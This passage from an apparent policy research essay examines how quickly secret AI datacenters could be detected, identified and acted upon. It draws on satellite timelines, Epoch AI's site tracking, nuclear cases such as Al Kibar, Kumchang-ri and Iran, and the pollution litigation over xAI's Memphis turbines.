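| 16 November 2024 | The strip is the beginning of a paved road | |
| 3 April 2025 | Foundations only partly laid | |
| 21 April 2025 | | "Steel structures" complete |
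| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark foundation layer | |
| 22 August 2025 | Metal frame close to complete, with bare foundation at the eastern end | |
| 13 November 2025 | Much of the roof in place | |

The first signs of work were visible at least 165 days before the announcement, which is longer than the 122 days Musk claimed it took to build all of Colossus 1. Nobody is known to have noticed the Ajman yards during those five months. The study reconstructed the timeline from old images after the location was known, so it shows when an observer could have noticed the project. In May 2024, the visible signs were two fenced yards near a housing development, which could have been the start of almost any construction project.

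The study's first two high-resolution images, from May and November 2024, are 197 days apart. A builder as fast as xAI could have completed a 122-day project between them with two and a half months to spare. The free October image has ten-metre pixels, which was enough detail to show disturbed ground.

Monitoring worked much better once construction was under way. For example, it showed that Khazna's claim about the steel was premature. An analyst who knows the address can date most of the visible stages to within weeks or a few months, depending on the images available.

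### How much Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's database gives a rough idea of how many AI datacenters a small group can find from public information. Epoch AI reports that its first 13 sites, in November 2025, had about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that coverage had reached an estimated 44% across 86 sites by September 2026. In November the estimate was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites.

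Epoch's database probably omits more than half of the world's AI computing capacity, but much of that capacity may not be hidden. Epoch looks mainly for the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency with its own satellites, heat imaging, informants and a larger staff would presumably find more.

Small sites are a more serious gap. Epoch AI acknowledges that many datacenters are under 100 MW and that together they could hold significant computing capacity. Even a single 100 MW site, with as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2, would have roughly 90,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the first Colossus cluster. The range depends on whether the 100 MW refers to facility power or IT power.

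Epoch can estimate what it has missed because it also tracks chip sales. If manufacturers have delivered 20 million chips and the known sites hold 9 million, the other 11 million must be elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. Comparing sales with known sites can show that chips are unaccounted for but not where they are, and an uncertainty range as wide as 30% to 78% could hide a very large secret project.

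### Coverage in China

No public list of Chinese AI datacenters is close to complete. The best attempt may be *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American policy organisation SCSP. It identified 207 AI datacenters owned by Chinese organisations, including two in other countries. Of the 207, 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced.

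An analyst at a research institute affiliated with China's industry ministry counted more than 250 datacenters begun or completed by mid-2024. If the two counts used the same definition, Strider and SCSP missed at least 45. The comparison is loose, though, and Strider and SCSP's summary says the official figure also includes datacenters that were only planned.

The sites came from a search of Chinese-language sources for terms such as "intelligent computing centre", and only those announced before March 2025 were included. The search therefore shows how many datacenters Chinese organisations were willing to talk about, and could not have found secret ones.

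ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the authorities in Horinger count 62 datacenter projects at various stages. Builders plan almost 90 in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, which relays a CNN report. Together, these projects outnumber the sites Epoch lists worldwide, although many of the projects may be small, unbuilt or not meant for AI.

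Coverage looks better when measured by computing capacity. Epoch estimates that the Huawei site at Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives another 123,000 for a campus in Ulanqab. Together, they have about 200,000 petaflops at the H100's usual 16-bit speed. State media put Inner Mongolia's total at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. If that figure uses the same measure, the two campuses account for a little over half of the region's capacity. Finding a few of the biggest sites can therefore reveal much of the computing power even when the list lacks most of the buildings.

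The Horinger site was easy to find because Huawei had announced it, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and the first building was operating by June 2025, twenty months later. Epoch has since followed the site closely in satellite images, including some in which coloured streaks on the cooling fans indicate that they were turning. This case doesn't test whether Epoch could find a Chinese datacenter whose owner wanted to keep it secret.

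Chinese builders can also work quickly. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* relays an Al Jazeera investigation of the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab. Satellite images showed fields and a small village there in July 2025, and the developer, Envision, delivered the first phase, with nearly 200 MW, about 15 months later. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that the first 120 MW took less than a year, citing SemiAnalysis researchers who visited in September 2026. The two accounts may use different start dates or count different parts of the first phase. Neither establishes when an outsider first noticed the work.

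### Whether a rushed project is easier to notice

Fast construction requires more workers at once, more deliveries each day and often its own power supply, so anyone living nearby would know that something large was going up. In Ulanqab, CNN's reporters saw a constant stream of workers having their faces scanned at the gates, while lorries drove past and traders sold noodles outside. ABC Color describes a travelling barber in Horinger who cuts the builders' hair for ten yuan.

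The best evidence that fast construction attracts attention comes from xAI's datacenter in Memphis, where the company's rented gas turbines caused a local controversy. Campaigners commissioned a flight over the site, and the photographs showed 35 turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15. After complaints, the company began removing some, and by October 2025 satellite images showed 12.

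Those photographs, however, date from the end of March 2025, almost seven months after Musk had declared the full cluster online. The turbines made the site conspicuous in time for a dispute over air pollution, but too late to help anyone stop the first training run. The campaigners also knew where to fly because the project had been public since June 2024.

Much of the success in finding American sites comes from public information. Companies announce their projects to attract investors, staff and customers. They have to file permits for diesel generators, and local governments often put the documents online. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that even Epoch's finding that 110,000 processors were running at Colossus 2 relied partly on Musk's posts. A company or government that wanted secrecy would publish none of this. CNN found no public opposition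 to datacenters in China, so complaints from neighbours would be less likely to provide clues there.

A builder can also save time by converting an existing building, as xAI did at Colossus 1. This skips the construction stages that satellites record best, so observers have to rely on the power and cooling equipment, which can appear only weeks before the chips start running.

The disagreement depends on whether the builder compresses the visible work or eliminates it. If a 4-month project involved as much visible activity as a 60-month one, observers might be just as likely to find it. In the earlier illustration, that would require the monthly chance of discovery to rise from 10% to 79%. For the 4-month project to be as likely to be found as a 12-month one, the monthly chance would have to rise to 27%.

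An increase to 27% seems plausible for a large campus on open land, with thousands of workers and a row of gas turbines. It seems much less plausible for a retrofit, and 79% is hard to believe for either without an announcement. Crowds and lorries only help detection if the people who see them can tell someone who is looking for a datacenter. Construction is hardest for outsiders to notice when it is quick and takes place in an existing building on a closed site, with an owner who keeps quiet. North Korea's enrichment hall at Yongbyon, built in 2009, met all of these conditions.

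## How long it takes to establish what a building is for

An observer who has found a suspicious building still has to work out its purpose. This stage, interpreting, took American intelligence between one and two years for a reactor in Syria. In North Korea, it took ten months to settle public suspicions about tunnels that turned out to be empty. Datacenters have no comparable record because no international agreement yet forbids any of them. An estimate therefore has to start from what analysts can infer from outside.

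### Al Kibar

American intelligence officials described the Syrian case to reporters in April 2008, seven months after Israel destroyed the building. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), gives at least a rough date for most steps.

From 2001 the officials had information on dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians, and by 2003 they judged that the dealings were probably nuclear. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images of the region and, in 2005 or 2006, found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. Its construction had probably begun in 2001.

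The Syrian building was already complete on the outside, and its exterior showed little of its purpose. Analysts looked for a cooling system, heavy ventilation and a large electricity supply, and saw none of them. The only good older images showed much the same exterior. Syria had chosen a site in a canyon, raised an earth mound to block the view from below, and hidden the outline of the reactor hall behind thin outer walls and a false roof. Without these additions, the building would have looked much like North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon.

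In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of ground-level photographs, taken over a period of time inside and outside the building. Some dated from before the false walls went up. One showed the top of the reactor vessel before workers had poured concrete around the vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, which were arranged much like those at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images to confirm that both showed the same building. The officials would not say where the photographs came from.

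Some evidence did become visible from above, but only late in construction. Pipes ran up the canyon to carry river water to an underground tank, and the site had no turbines, fuel store or irrigation pipes to suggest another use for the water. Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August 2007. After that, the officials said, the reactor could have started at any time, although weeks to months of testing were likely. Israel bombed it on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

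Even then, the officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that its plutonium was meant for weapons. They believed it was, because they could think of no other use for the plutonium, but they had found no reprocessing plant in the area and no sign of work on a bomb. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, sounded firmer, saying that the administration had "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

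An undeclared reactor was a breach of Syria's obligations even without evidence that it was meant for weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, pointed out that Syria had to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility, according to VOA, the American government broadcaster.

The IAEA took much longer to reach its own conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* quotes Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, as saying the building had been "a military site under construction". Syria blew up the ruins in October 2007 and put a new building on top. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. In May 2011, 44 months after the strike, the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

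Slow construction helped the observers a great deal. Syria spent about six years on the reactor. If it had taken three, as Britain did at Windscale, the reactor could have been running in 2004, before American analysts had found the building. The warm water it returned to the river might then have helped them identify it, but the reactor would already have been making plutonium.

### Kumchang-ri

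The suspicion that an underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea was nuclear proved wrong, or at least premature. Satellite images showed tunnels and pipelines under construction there in 1989, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* (another spelling of the name). Suspicion grew when it emerged that the military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was also working there. Some analysts inferred from the heaps of excavated soil that the underground space was large enough for a reactor or a reprocessing plant. The dams and pipeline could have belonged to a cooling system.

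The *New York Times* made the suspicion public on 17 August 1998. By November, some American officials were speaking as if the matter were settled. Charles Kartman of the State Department said there was "compelling evidence" of a nuclear purpose, according to CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War*. A newspaper report summarised by the Nautilus Institute cited an unnamed official as saying there was "no doubt" that the site was for a nuclear weapon.

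Some of the evidence was so weak that people could draw the same conclusion from opposite observations. The unnamed official pointed to the lack of an electricity grid near the site. A South Korean opposition legislator cited the installation of electric wiring as proof that the site was nuclear, according to *Kumchangni*, an old Federation of American Scientists page.

C. Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department official who had visited North Korea thirteen times, had already argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998) that the pictures could not settle the question. He had found underground construction quite normal in the country. Many factories and most military installations were underground because its leaders remembered the American bombing during the Korean War. At one mountain resort, thousands of workers were tunnelling into granite to build an exhibition hall for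 gifts to Kim Jong-il. Quinones recommended sending people to look at the suspected site.

His general point was sound, but his helicopter flight close to the reported location, on which he had noticed nothing unusual, was poor evidence for it. The newspaper had put the site north-east of Yongbyon, but Kumchang-ri is to the north-west, so he had probably flown over the wrong area.

Getting permission to look took most of the time. North Korea wanted compensation, reportedly as much as $300 million, if the suspicions proved unfounded, according to The Independent's *Koreans refuse access to `reactor'*. It had dropped that demand by mid-December, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access*, and reached an agreement with the United States on 16 March 1999. The United States offered a potato-growing project and kept sending food aid, which it insisted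 was purely humanitarian, according to the Arms Control Association. NTI values the food that North Korea received after the inspection at about $300 million.

A team of fourteen Americans visited the site from 20 May to the evening of 22 May. The team measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, according to the State Department report reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Most of the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there. On 25 June the State Department announced that the site did not violate the 1994 agreement under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme.

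Empty tunnels were not enough to clear the site. *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) reports that State Department spokesman James Rubin acknowledged that construction had not reached the stage at which any relevant equipment would be present. The tunnels' size and layout were more informative. According to FAS, the US government concluded from them that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to reprocessing, though North Korea could still adapt them with substantial changes.

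Nobody has publicly established what the tunnels were for. When a reporter asked Rubin whether the suspicions were justified, he declined to prejudge the team's findings, according to a U.S. Department of State transcript. Washington File's *Text* (2000) reported that a second team found the site unchanged in May 2000.

Analysts still disagree even about the area around the tunnels. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) identifies a site one kilometre away as a probable place for testing the explosive parts of nuclear weapons, but another group had labelled it a missile launch site. Albright and Faragasso knew from officials in the region that there was a test site somewhere nearby, which illustrates how much an analyst's interpretation of an image can depend on what they have heard beforehand.

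| Site | Starting point | Finding | Time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Kibar, American intelligence | 2005–06, building found in satellite images | Spring 2007, a reactor | About 1–2 years | Photographs from inside |
| Al Kibar, IAEA | 6 September 2007, Israeli strike | May 2011, very likely a reactor | 44 months | Uranium particles, images and information from governments |
| Kumchang-ri, from the first images | 1989, tunnels and pipelines seen | 25 June 1999, no reactor or reprocessing plant | About 10 years | Measurements inside the tunnels |
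| Kumchang-ri, from the press report | 17 August 1998, suspicion made public | 25 June 1999, as above | 10 months | As above |

Of the ten months after the press report, negotiations took seven, preparations for the visit took two, and analysis of the results took one. The inspection itself took three days. An existing agreement giving inspectors access could have prevented most of the delay.

Without such access, taking ten months to establish what a building is for would be too slow for a fast AI project. At Kumchang-ri, 312 days passed between the newspaper report and the official finding. xAI took 299 days to get from the first roadworks at Colossus 1 to the release of Grok 3.

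### Warehouse, datacenter or AI datacenter

A finished datacenter is easier to recognise than Al Kibar was. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a very large building with only lorries or loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. A datacenter's backup generators look like neat rows of thin rectangles without fans, while gas turbines are larger and have round exhaust stacks.

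An analyst who relies on these signs will misjudge some buildings. A nearby substation may serve another customer. A converted factory keeps its loading bays. xAI's building in Memphis has 61, so it could have been mistaken for a warehouse until the extra cooling and power equipment arrived. After that, an analyst with a sharp image could probably have identified it as a datacenter within days.

It is harder to tell an AI datacenter from one that stores photographs or runs company websites. AI chips draw far more power per rack than ordinary servers, so a lot of cooling for a small floor area suggests AI. But cryptocurrency mines are also compact and power-hungry, and a lack of visible cooling doesn't rule out AI, as Amazon's buildings show.

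Images taken during construction may help, because the foundations sometimes show where the rows of racks will go. The Federation of American Scientists thinks analysts could use these images to estimate a hall's capacity. That method wouldn't work for a retrofit.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the owner has to remove that heat to keep the chips running. An analyst can therefore estimate a datacenter's maximum IT power from its cooling equipment:

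IT power ≈ number of cooling units × heat each unit can remove

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment. Cooling towers are large blocks with a few wide fans on top, while air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with many small fans. The analyst then counts the units, measures their fans, and uses manufacturers' specifications for similar models to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The total gives an estimate of IT power, and multiplying that by about 1.3 gives the facility power.

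Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in an image from 8 September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. SpaceX later reported in a share prospectus that the first cluster had about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers that hold the chips, and puts the total for all computing equipment at 239 MW. The estimate from the chillers was 5% or 16% too low, depending on which figure it should be compared with. Some of the difference may come from equipment that xAI added before the cluster started in October.

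Epoch AI warns that its cooling estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of two. An image doesn't show how fast the fans turn, how many units are spares or whether more equipment is indoors. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW. The published plan was 300 MW.

The method did better at Colossus 2 in June 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the site could support about 850 MW of IT power based on its cooling equipment, and about 900 MW based on its gas turbines. These estimates were 10% and 5% below Epoch AI's final figure of 946 MW, which was based on the prospectus. The results are encouraging, but the test was not blind, because Epoch AI also used the prospectus to decide which stage of the expansion each image showed.

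Cooling equipment limits how much a site can run, but the owner may be running much less. Chillers can sit on a roof for months before anyone switches them on, as happened at the New Jersey building that SynMax filmed with a thermal camera.

### Musk's claim of one gigawatt

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first training cluster to reach 1 GW. Epoch AI disagreed, estimating that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. Its record of the site lists 239 MW of IT power on 13 January, which would be about 310 MW for the whole facility. An image from that day showed one array of large fans almost complete and two more that seemed to be under construction.

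A facility that draws 1 GW has roughly 770 MW of IT power (1,000 / 1.3). If Epoch AI had underestimated the cooling by its full factor of two, the true figure would have been 700 MW, still less than the 770 MW needed. Musk may have meant the capacity that xAI had planned or ordered, but the site almost certainly could not run 1 GW of equipment at the time.

SpaceX's prospectus supports Epoch AI. It lists about 210 MW of compute power for the first cluster and 220 MW for the second, which Epoch AI thinks came online around April. With the usual allowances for other computing equipment and cooling, the two together would need about 640 MW, so the site was still well short of 1 GW almost three months after Musk's announcement.

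Checking this claim was fairly easy because analysts already knew the address, had recent images and only needed to tell 350 MW from 1,000 MW. Musk also had no reason to hide cooling equipment, since he was claiming more capacity than the images showed. The owner of a secret datacenter would want it to look smaller and could put chillers indoors or spread the chips over several buildings, so a low estimate from outside would be much weaker evidence that the site was small.

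### Heim and Pilz's doubts about satellite images

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell the number, type or power consumption of chips from an image. In its 2026 study, the Federation accepts that images can't show chips or anything else indoors, but says they are valuable for checking construction progress and roughly estimating capacity.

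On power, the Federation of American Scientists has the better case. The cooling method was useful at both Memphis sites, and the margin was wide enough to reject Musk's claim. Heim and Pilz were right that capacity differs from consumption. Heat-sensing satellites may make consumption easier to estimate, and the Federation points to HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, whose images have a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

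Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips remain convincing. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of IT power ran about 720 H100s at Colossus 1 in 2024, but the newer chips in the first cluster at Colossus 2 supplied about 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If an analyst correctly estimates that an unfamiliar site has 200 MW of IT power, the site has between 144,000 and 233,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chips. If the estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the range widens to between 72,000 and 465,000.

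Whether that range is narrow enough depends on the rule. It would be enough to conclude that the site holds far more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not to enforce a limit of 200,000.

### Owners, users and workloads

An image doesn't show who owns a datacenter or who uses it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, as the owner of Colossus 2, and lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor as its users. Anthropic, which competes with SpaceXAI, was due to start using the site in June 2026. It could become a customer without any visible change to the building, and outsiders know about the arrangement because the companies disclosed it.

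The most important question for an AI agreement may be whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would be difficult to distinguish the two by power consumption if a government were trying to deceive inspectors. They think it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record what known kinds of work look like on those chips and compare other work with those records.

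Scher and Thiergart also describe a more direct check, in which the owner keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors rerun some of the listed jobs. The inspectors then work out whether the chips had enough unexplained hours for a forbidden training run. Both sides would need to trust the computers used for the reruns not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order".

Another approach is to make training impractical rather than try to recognise it. Inspectors could let chips exchange data quickly within groups of 128 but allow each group only a very slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text to users but not the much larger volumes of data that training across many groups requires. Scher and Thiergart think owners could do this with minor changes to existing technology, but the approach would still need inspectors on site.

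Because secret datacenters may be hard to find, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips from the factory onward. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. More advanced methods would take longer. One design for a tamper-resistant processor to monitor AI chips might take up to two years to develop and test, and owners would then have to fit it to their existing chips.

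Covert training could also run across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that could contribute to a large run. Inspectors might therefore have to establish the purpose of many small datacenters, none of which would look suspicious alone.

Photographs from inside Al Kibar showed that the building housed a reactor, because a reactor vessel is easy to recognise, but photographs of racks in a datacenter would not show what the chips were being used for. An employee who knew about the work would be more useful, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Establishing the datacenter's purpose could then take only days, but nobody can predict when a whistleblower will come forward.

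### The base-rate problem

A fairly accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms if its target is rare. This base-rate problem would affect any attempt to identify forbidden datacenters from a distance.

In a hypothetical example, a country has 1,000 datacenters, 10 of which are used for forbidden training. A test based on power use, cooling and network connections flags 90% of the forbidden sites and wrongly flags 10% of the permitted ones.

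| Type of site | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | 10 | 9 |
| Permitted work | 990 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 108 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged sites are breaking the rule. If an inspection team needs a month per site, one team will take nine years to inspect all 108, and nine teams will take a year. By then, many of the training runs would be over.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last forbidden site. If the test wrongly flagged only 1% of the permitted sites, the list would shrink to about 19 sites, almost half of them forbidden. A second test could have a similar effect if it didn't make the same errors as the first. Two tests that both rely on power use would probably wrongly flag many of the same buildings.

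Undeclared nuclear plants are even rarer, so the initial search for them is harder. Suppose the same country has 1,000 industrial buildings large enough for an enrichment hall, and one of them contains centrifuges. A test with the same accuracy would produce about 100 false alarms and would probably flag the right building. Kumchang-ri was a false alarm of this kind, in a country where tunnels, dams and military construction crews were common.

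Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and must declare their nuclear plants to the IAEA, so inspectors who find an undeclared centrifuge hall have already found a breach. At the 108 datacenters, inspectors would find chips in every building and would still have to establish what each owner was using them for.

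## How long it takes to act on a finding

Detecting a violation achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in *After Detection—What?* (1961), when governments were discussing a nuclear test ban and worrying mostly about how to catch violators. He argued that even near-certain detection won't deter a government that expects to discourage, avoid or withstand the reaction.

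He had set out the possible reactions a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might also respond politically, restore its forces to what they would have been without the agreement, or go further.

Iklé doubted that the milder reactions would work, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. People around the world soon forget a violation, and the injured country may not want to put its other policies at risk. Restoring the military balance is a weak deterrent because a cheat gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Harsher penalties would deter better, but they would also put a greater burden on the injured country.

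By 2001 governments had better tools, including specialised inspection bodies and more experience with sanctions. But Roberts noticed a new problem with treaties that have many members. A violation often threatens only a few neighbours, so the others have little reason to pay for enforcement.

For spare time, a resolution or a lawsuit counts only once it stops the work or changes what the owner does.

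### Iran since 2002

The response to Iran's enrichment programme is unusually well documented. The table starts from 14 August 2002, when an exile group revealed Natanz. Most of the dates up to 2015 come from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023).

| Response | Date | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the IAEA visits Natanz | February 2003 | 6 months |
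| IAEA board calls on Iran to suspend enrichment | 12 September 2003 | 1 year 1 month |
| Iran agrees to suspend enrichment | 21 October 2003 | 1 year 2 months |
| IAEA board finds Iran in non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 3 years 1 month |
| IAEA board refers Iran to the UN Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 3 years 6 months |
| First UN sanctions | 23 December 2006 | 4 years 4 months |
| Nuclear deal | 14 July 2015 | 12 years 11 months |
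| Israel attacks nuclear sites, followed by the United States | From 13 June 2025 | 22 years 10 months |
| Israel and the United States attack again | From 28 February 2026 | 23 years 6 months |

The disclosure did not establish that Iran had broken any rule, so part of the time before the formal finding of non-compliance in September 2005 was spent interpreting the evidence rather than responding to it. The first UN sanctions came 15 months after that finding, and the nuclear deal came almost ten years after it.

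Iran kept working for much of that time. It announced its first enrichment to about 3.5% in April 2006, two months after the referral and eight months before the sanctions. It began enriching to 20% in February 2010. The Security Council expanded sanctions that June, and the European Union banned Iranian oil from July 2012, but by November 2012 Iran had installed all of the roughly 2,800 centrifuges Fordow was designed to hold.

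The earliest response was in some ways the most effective. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment 14 months after the disclosure, when it faced inspections and a deadline from the IAEA board but no UN sanctions. The suspension was incomplete and didn't last, but American intelligence agencies judged in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had stopped its weapons work in the autumn of 2003.

The response to Iran's nuclear programme took years but may still have helped, since Iran still has no known nuclear weapon. Iran's government repeatedly paused or slowed the programme, which gave diplomats more time. They could not have counted on such delays from a government racing to build a bomb.

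### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for not explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day. According to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*, the second war also started one day after an IAEA report of renewed activity near the bombed sites.

An air force can strike within hours of an order, but the planning and the political decision take much longer, so neither case means that governments can respond in a day. Governments had been arguing about Iran's programme for more than twenty years, and the IAEA had investigated the uranium traces for several. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026) notes that Donald Trump had massed American forces in the region before the February 2026 report.

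The IAEA board took 15 months to refer Iran to the UN Security Council after its 2025 finding of non-compliance, compared with a little over four months in 2005–06. Two wars took place during those 15 months, one in 2025 and one in 2026. The board approved the referral on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the Security Council, so the referral is unlikely to lead to anything.

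UN sanctions had already returned by then, through a much faster route. The 2015 deal included a procedure that would restore the old sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions were back a month later. Agreeing on a penalty in advance can evidently save a year or more. But the penalty was not effective, because Iran still refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

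The United States and Iran came close to a settlement in June 2026. The Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that a draft memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and that the United States would have waived sanctions in return. Turse (2026) reported in *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* that the ceasefire was already failing by 8 July.

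On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement and would maintain its naval blockade, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. By then, inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for more than 17 months.

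### The turbines at Colossus 1

The only measured case for datacenters is a local dispute over air pollution from the gas turbines that power xAI's sites. The campaigners wanted cleaner air and were not trying to stop xAI from training models, so the case is only a rough guide to enforcing a treaty. However, it provides dates for how quickly the authorities dealt with a company that was building fast.

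When the campaigners photographed 35 turbines at the site on 31 March 2025, xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The Federation of American Scientists writes that the company was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI removed 20 turbines and then obtained permits for the other 15. xAI had approval for 15 permanent turbines by July 2025.

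The approval came about three months after the photographs, but 13 months after the first generators arrived in June 2024. In those 13 months xAI built the cluster, doubled it to 200,000 chips, and trained and released Grok 3.

Cleanview links the turbine removals to the site's new substations, which left xAI needing fewer turbines, so the complaints may not have been the main reason. Nothing in the public record suggests that xAI had to switch off any chips.

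### The lawsuit over Colossus 2

xAI used the same method on a larger scale for Colossus 2, with turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator accepted that turbines on trailers were temporary and mobile, which let them run for up to a year without air permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite position in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued that April.

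The table shows what xAI had on the ground at each stage of the dispute. IT power is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Date | Official or legal step | State of the site |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Regulator says no permits are needed | Construction under way |
| August–December 2025 | None | Turbines installed; first cluster running from October |
| 14 April 2026 | NAACP sues | About 490 MW of IT power |
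| Mid-May 2026 | NAACP asks for an emergency injunction | 59 turbines, by Cleanview's count |
| June 2026 | Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the case | 946 MW of IT power |
| July 2026 | Regulator counts the turbines | 69 turbines |
| 19 October 2026 | Judge rejects the Justice Department's request | Turbines still running |
| 30 October 2026 | Judge rejects xAI's request to dismiss the case | Turbines still running |

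Judge Debra Brown took six and a half months to decide that the NAACP's lawsuit could go ahead. xAI had taken just under eight months to get Colossus 2 from land clearing to its first running cluster. In the two months after the NAACP sued, xAI added roughly 450 MW of IT power, more than three times what the original 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 needed.

The plaintiffs also struggled to keep count of the turbines. Their complaint listed at least 27 on 7 April, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), but the regulator later confirmed that there had been 46. By July there were 69, which could generate about 1,775 MW, as Gaffney (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*.

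On 30 October, Brown rejected the argument that the turbines were "mobile sources" exempt from the rules. She had still not decided whether to order them shut down. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the state had meanwhile allowed some of them to run five months beyond the one-year limit because the permanent turbines were late.

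In August the company promised to replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). If it keeps that promise, the last unpermitted turbine may leave about two years after the first arrived, and the datacenter would run the whole time.

Power is still a strong source of leverage over datacenters. xAI told the court that its datacenters "cannot currently function" without the turbines, so an injunction could shut down much of the computing almost at once. Most of the delay came from deciding whether anyone had the right to switch off the turbines.

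The Justice Department's intervention may be the most relevant part of the case for a treaty. The department argued that the datacenter mattered to national security, and the Pentagon confirmed using xAI's models. Brown considered those concerns irrelevant to the case. A foreign government trying to close the same site would face opposition from the American government, and no judge could overrule that opposition.

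### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes a form of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), that would avoid courts and councils. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

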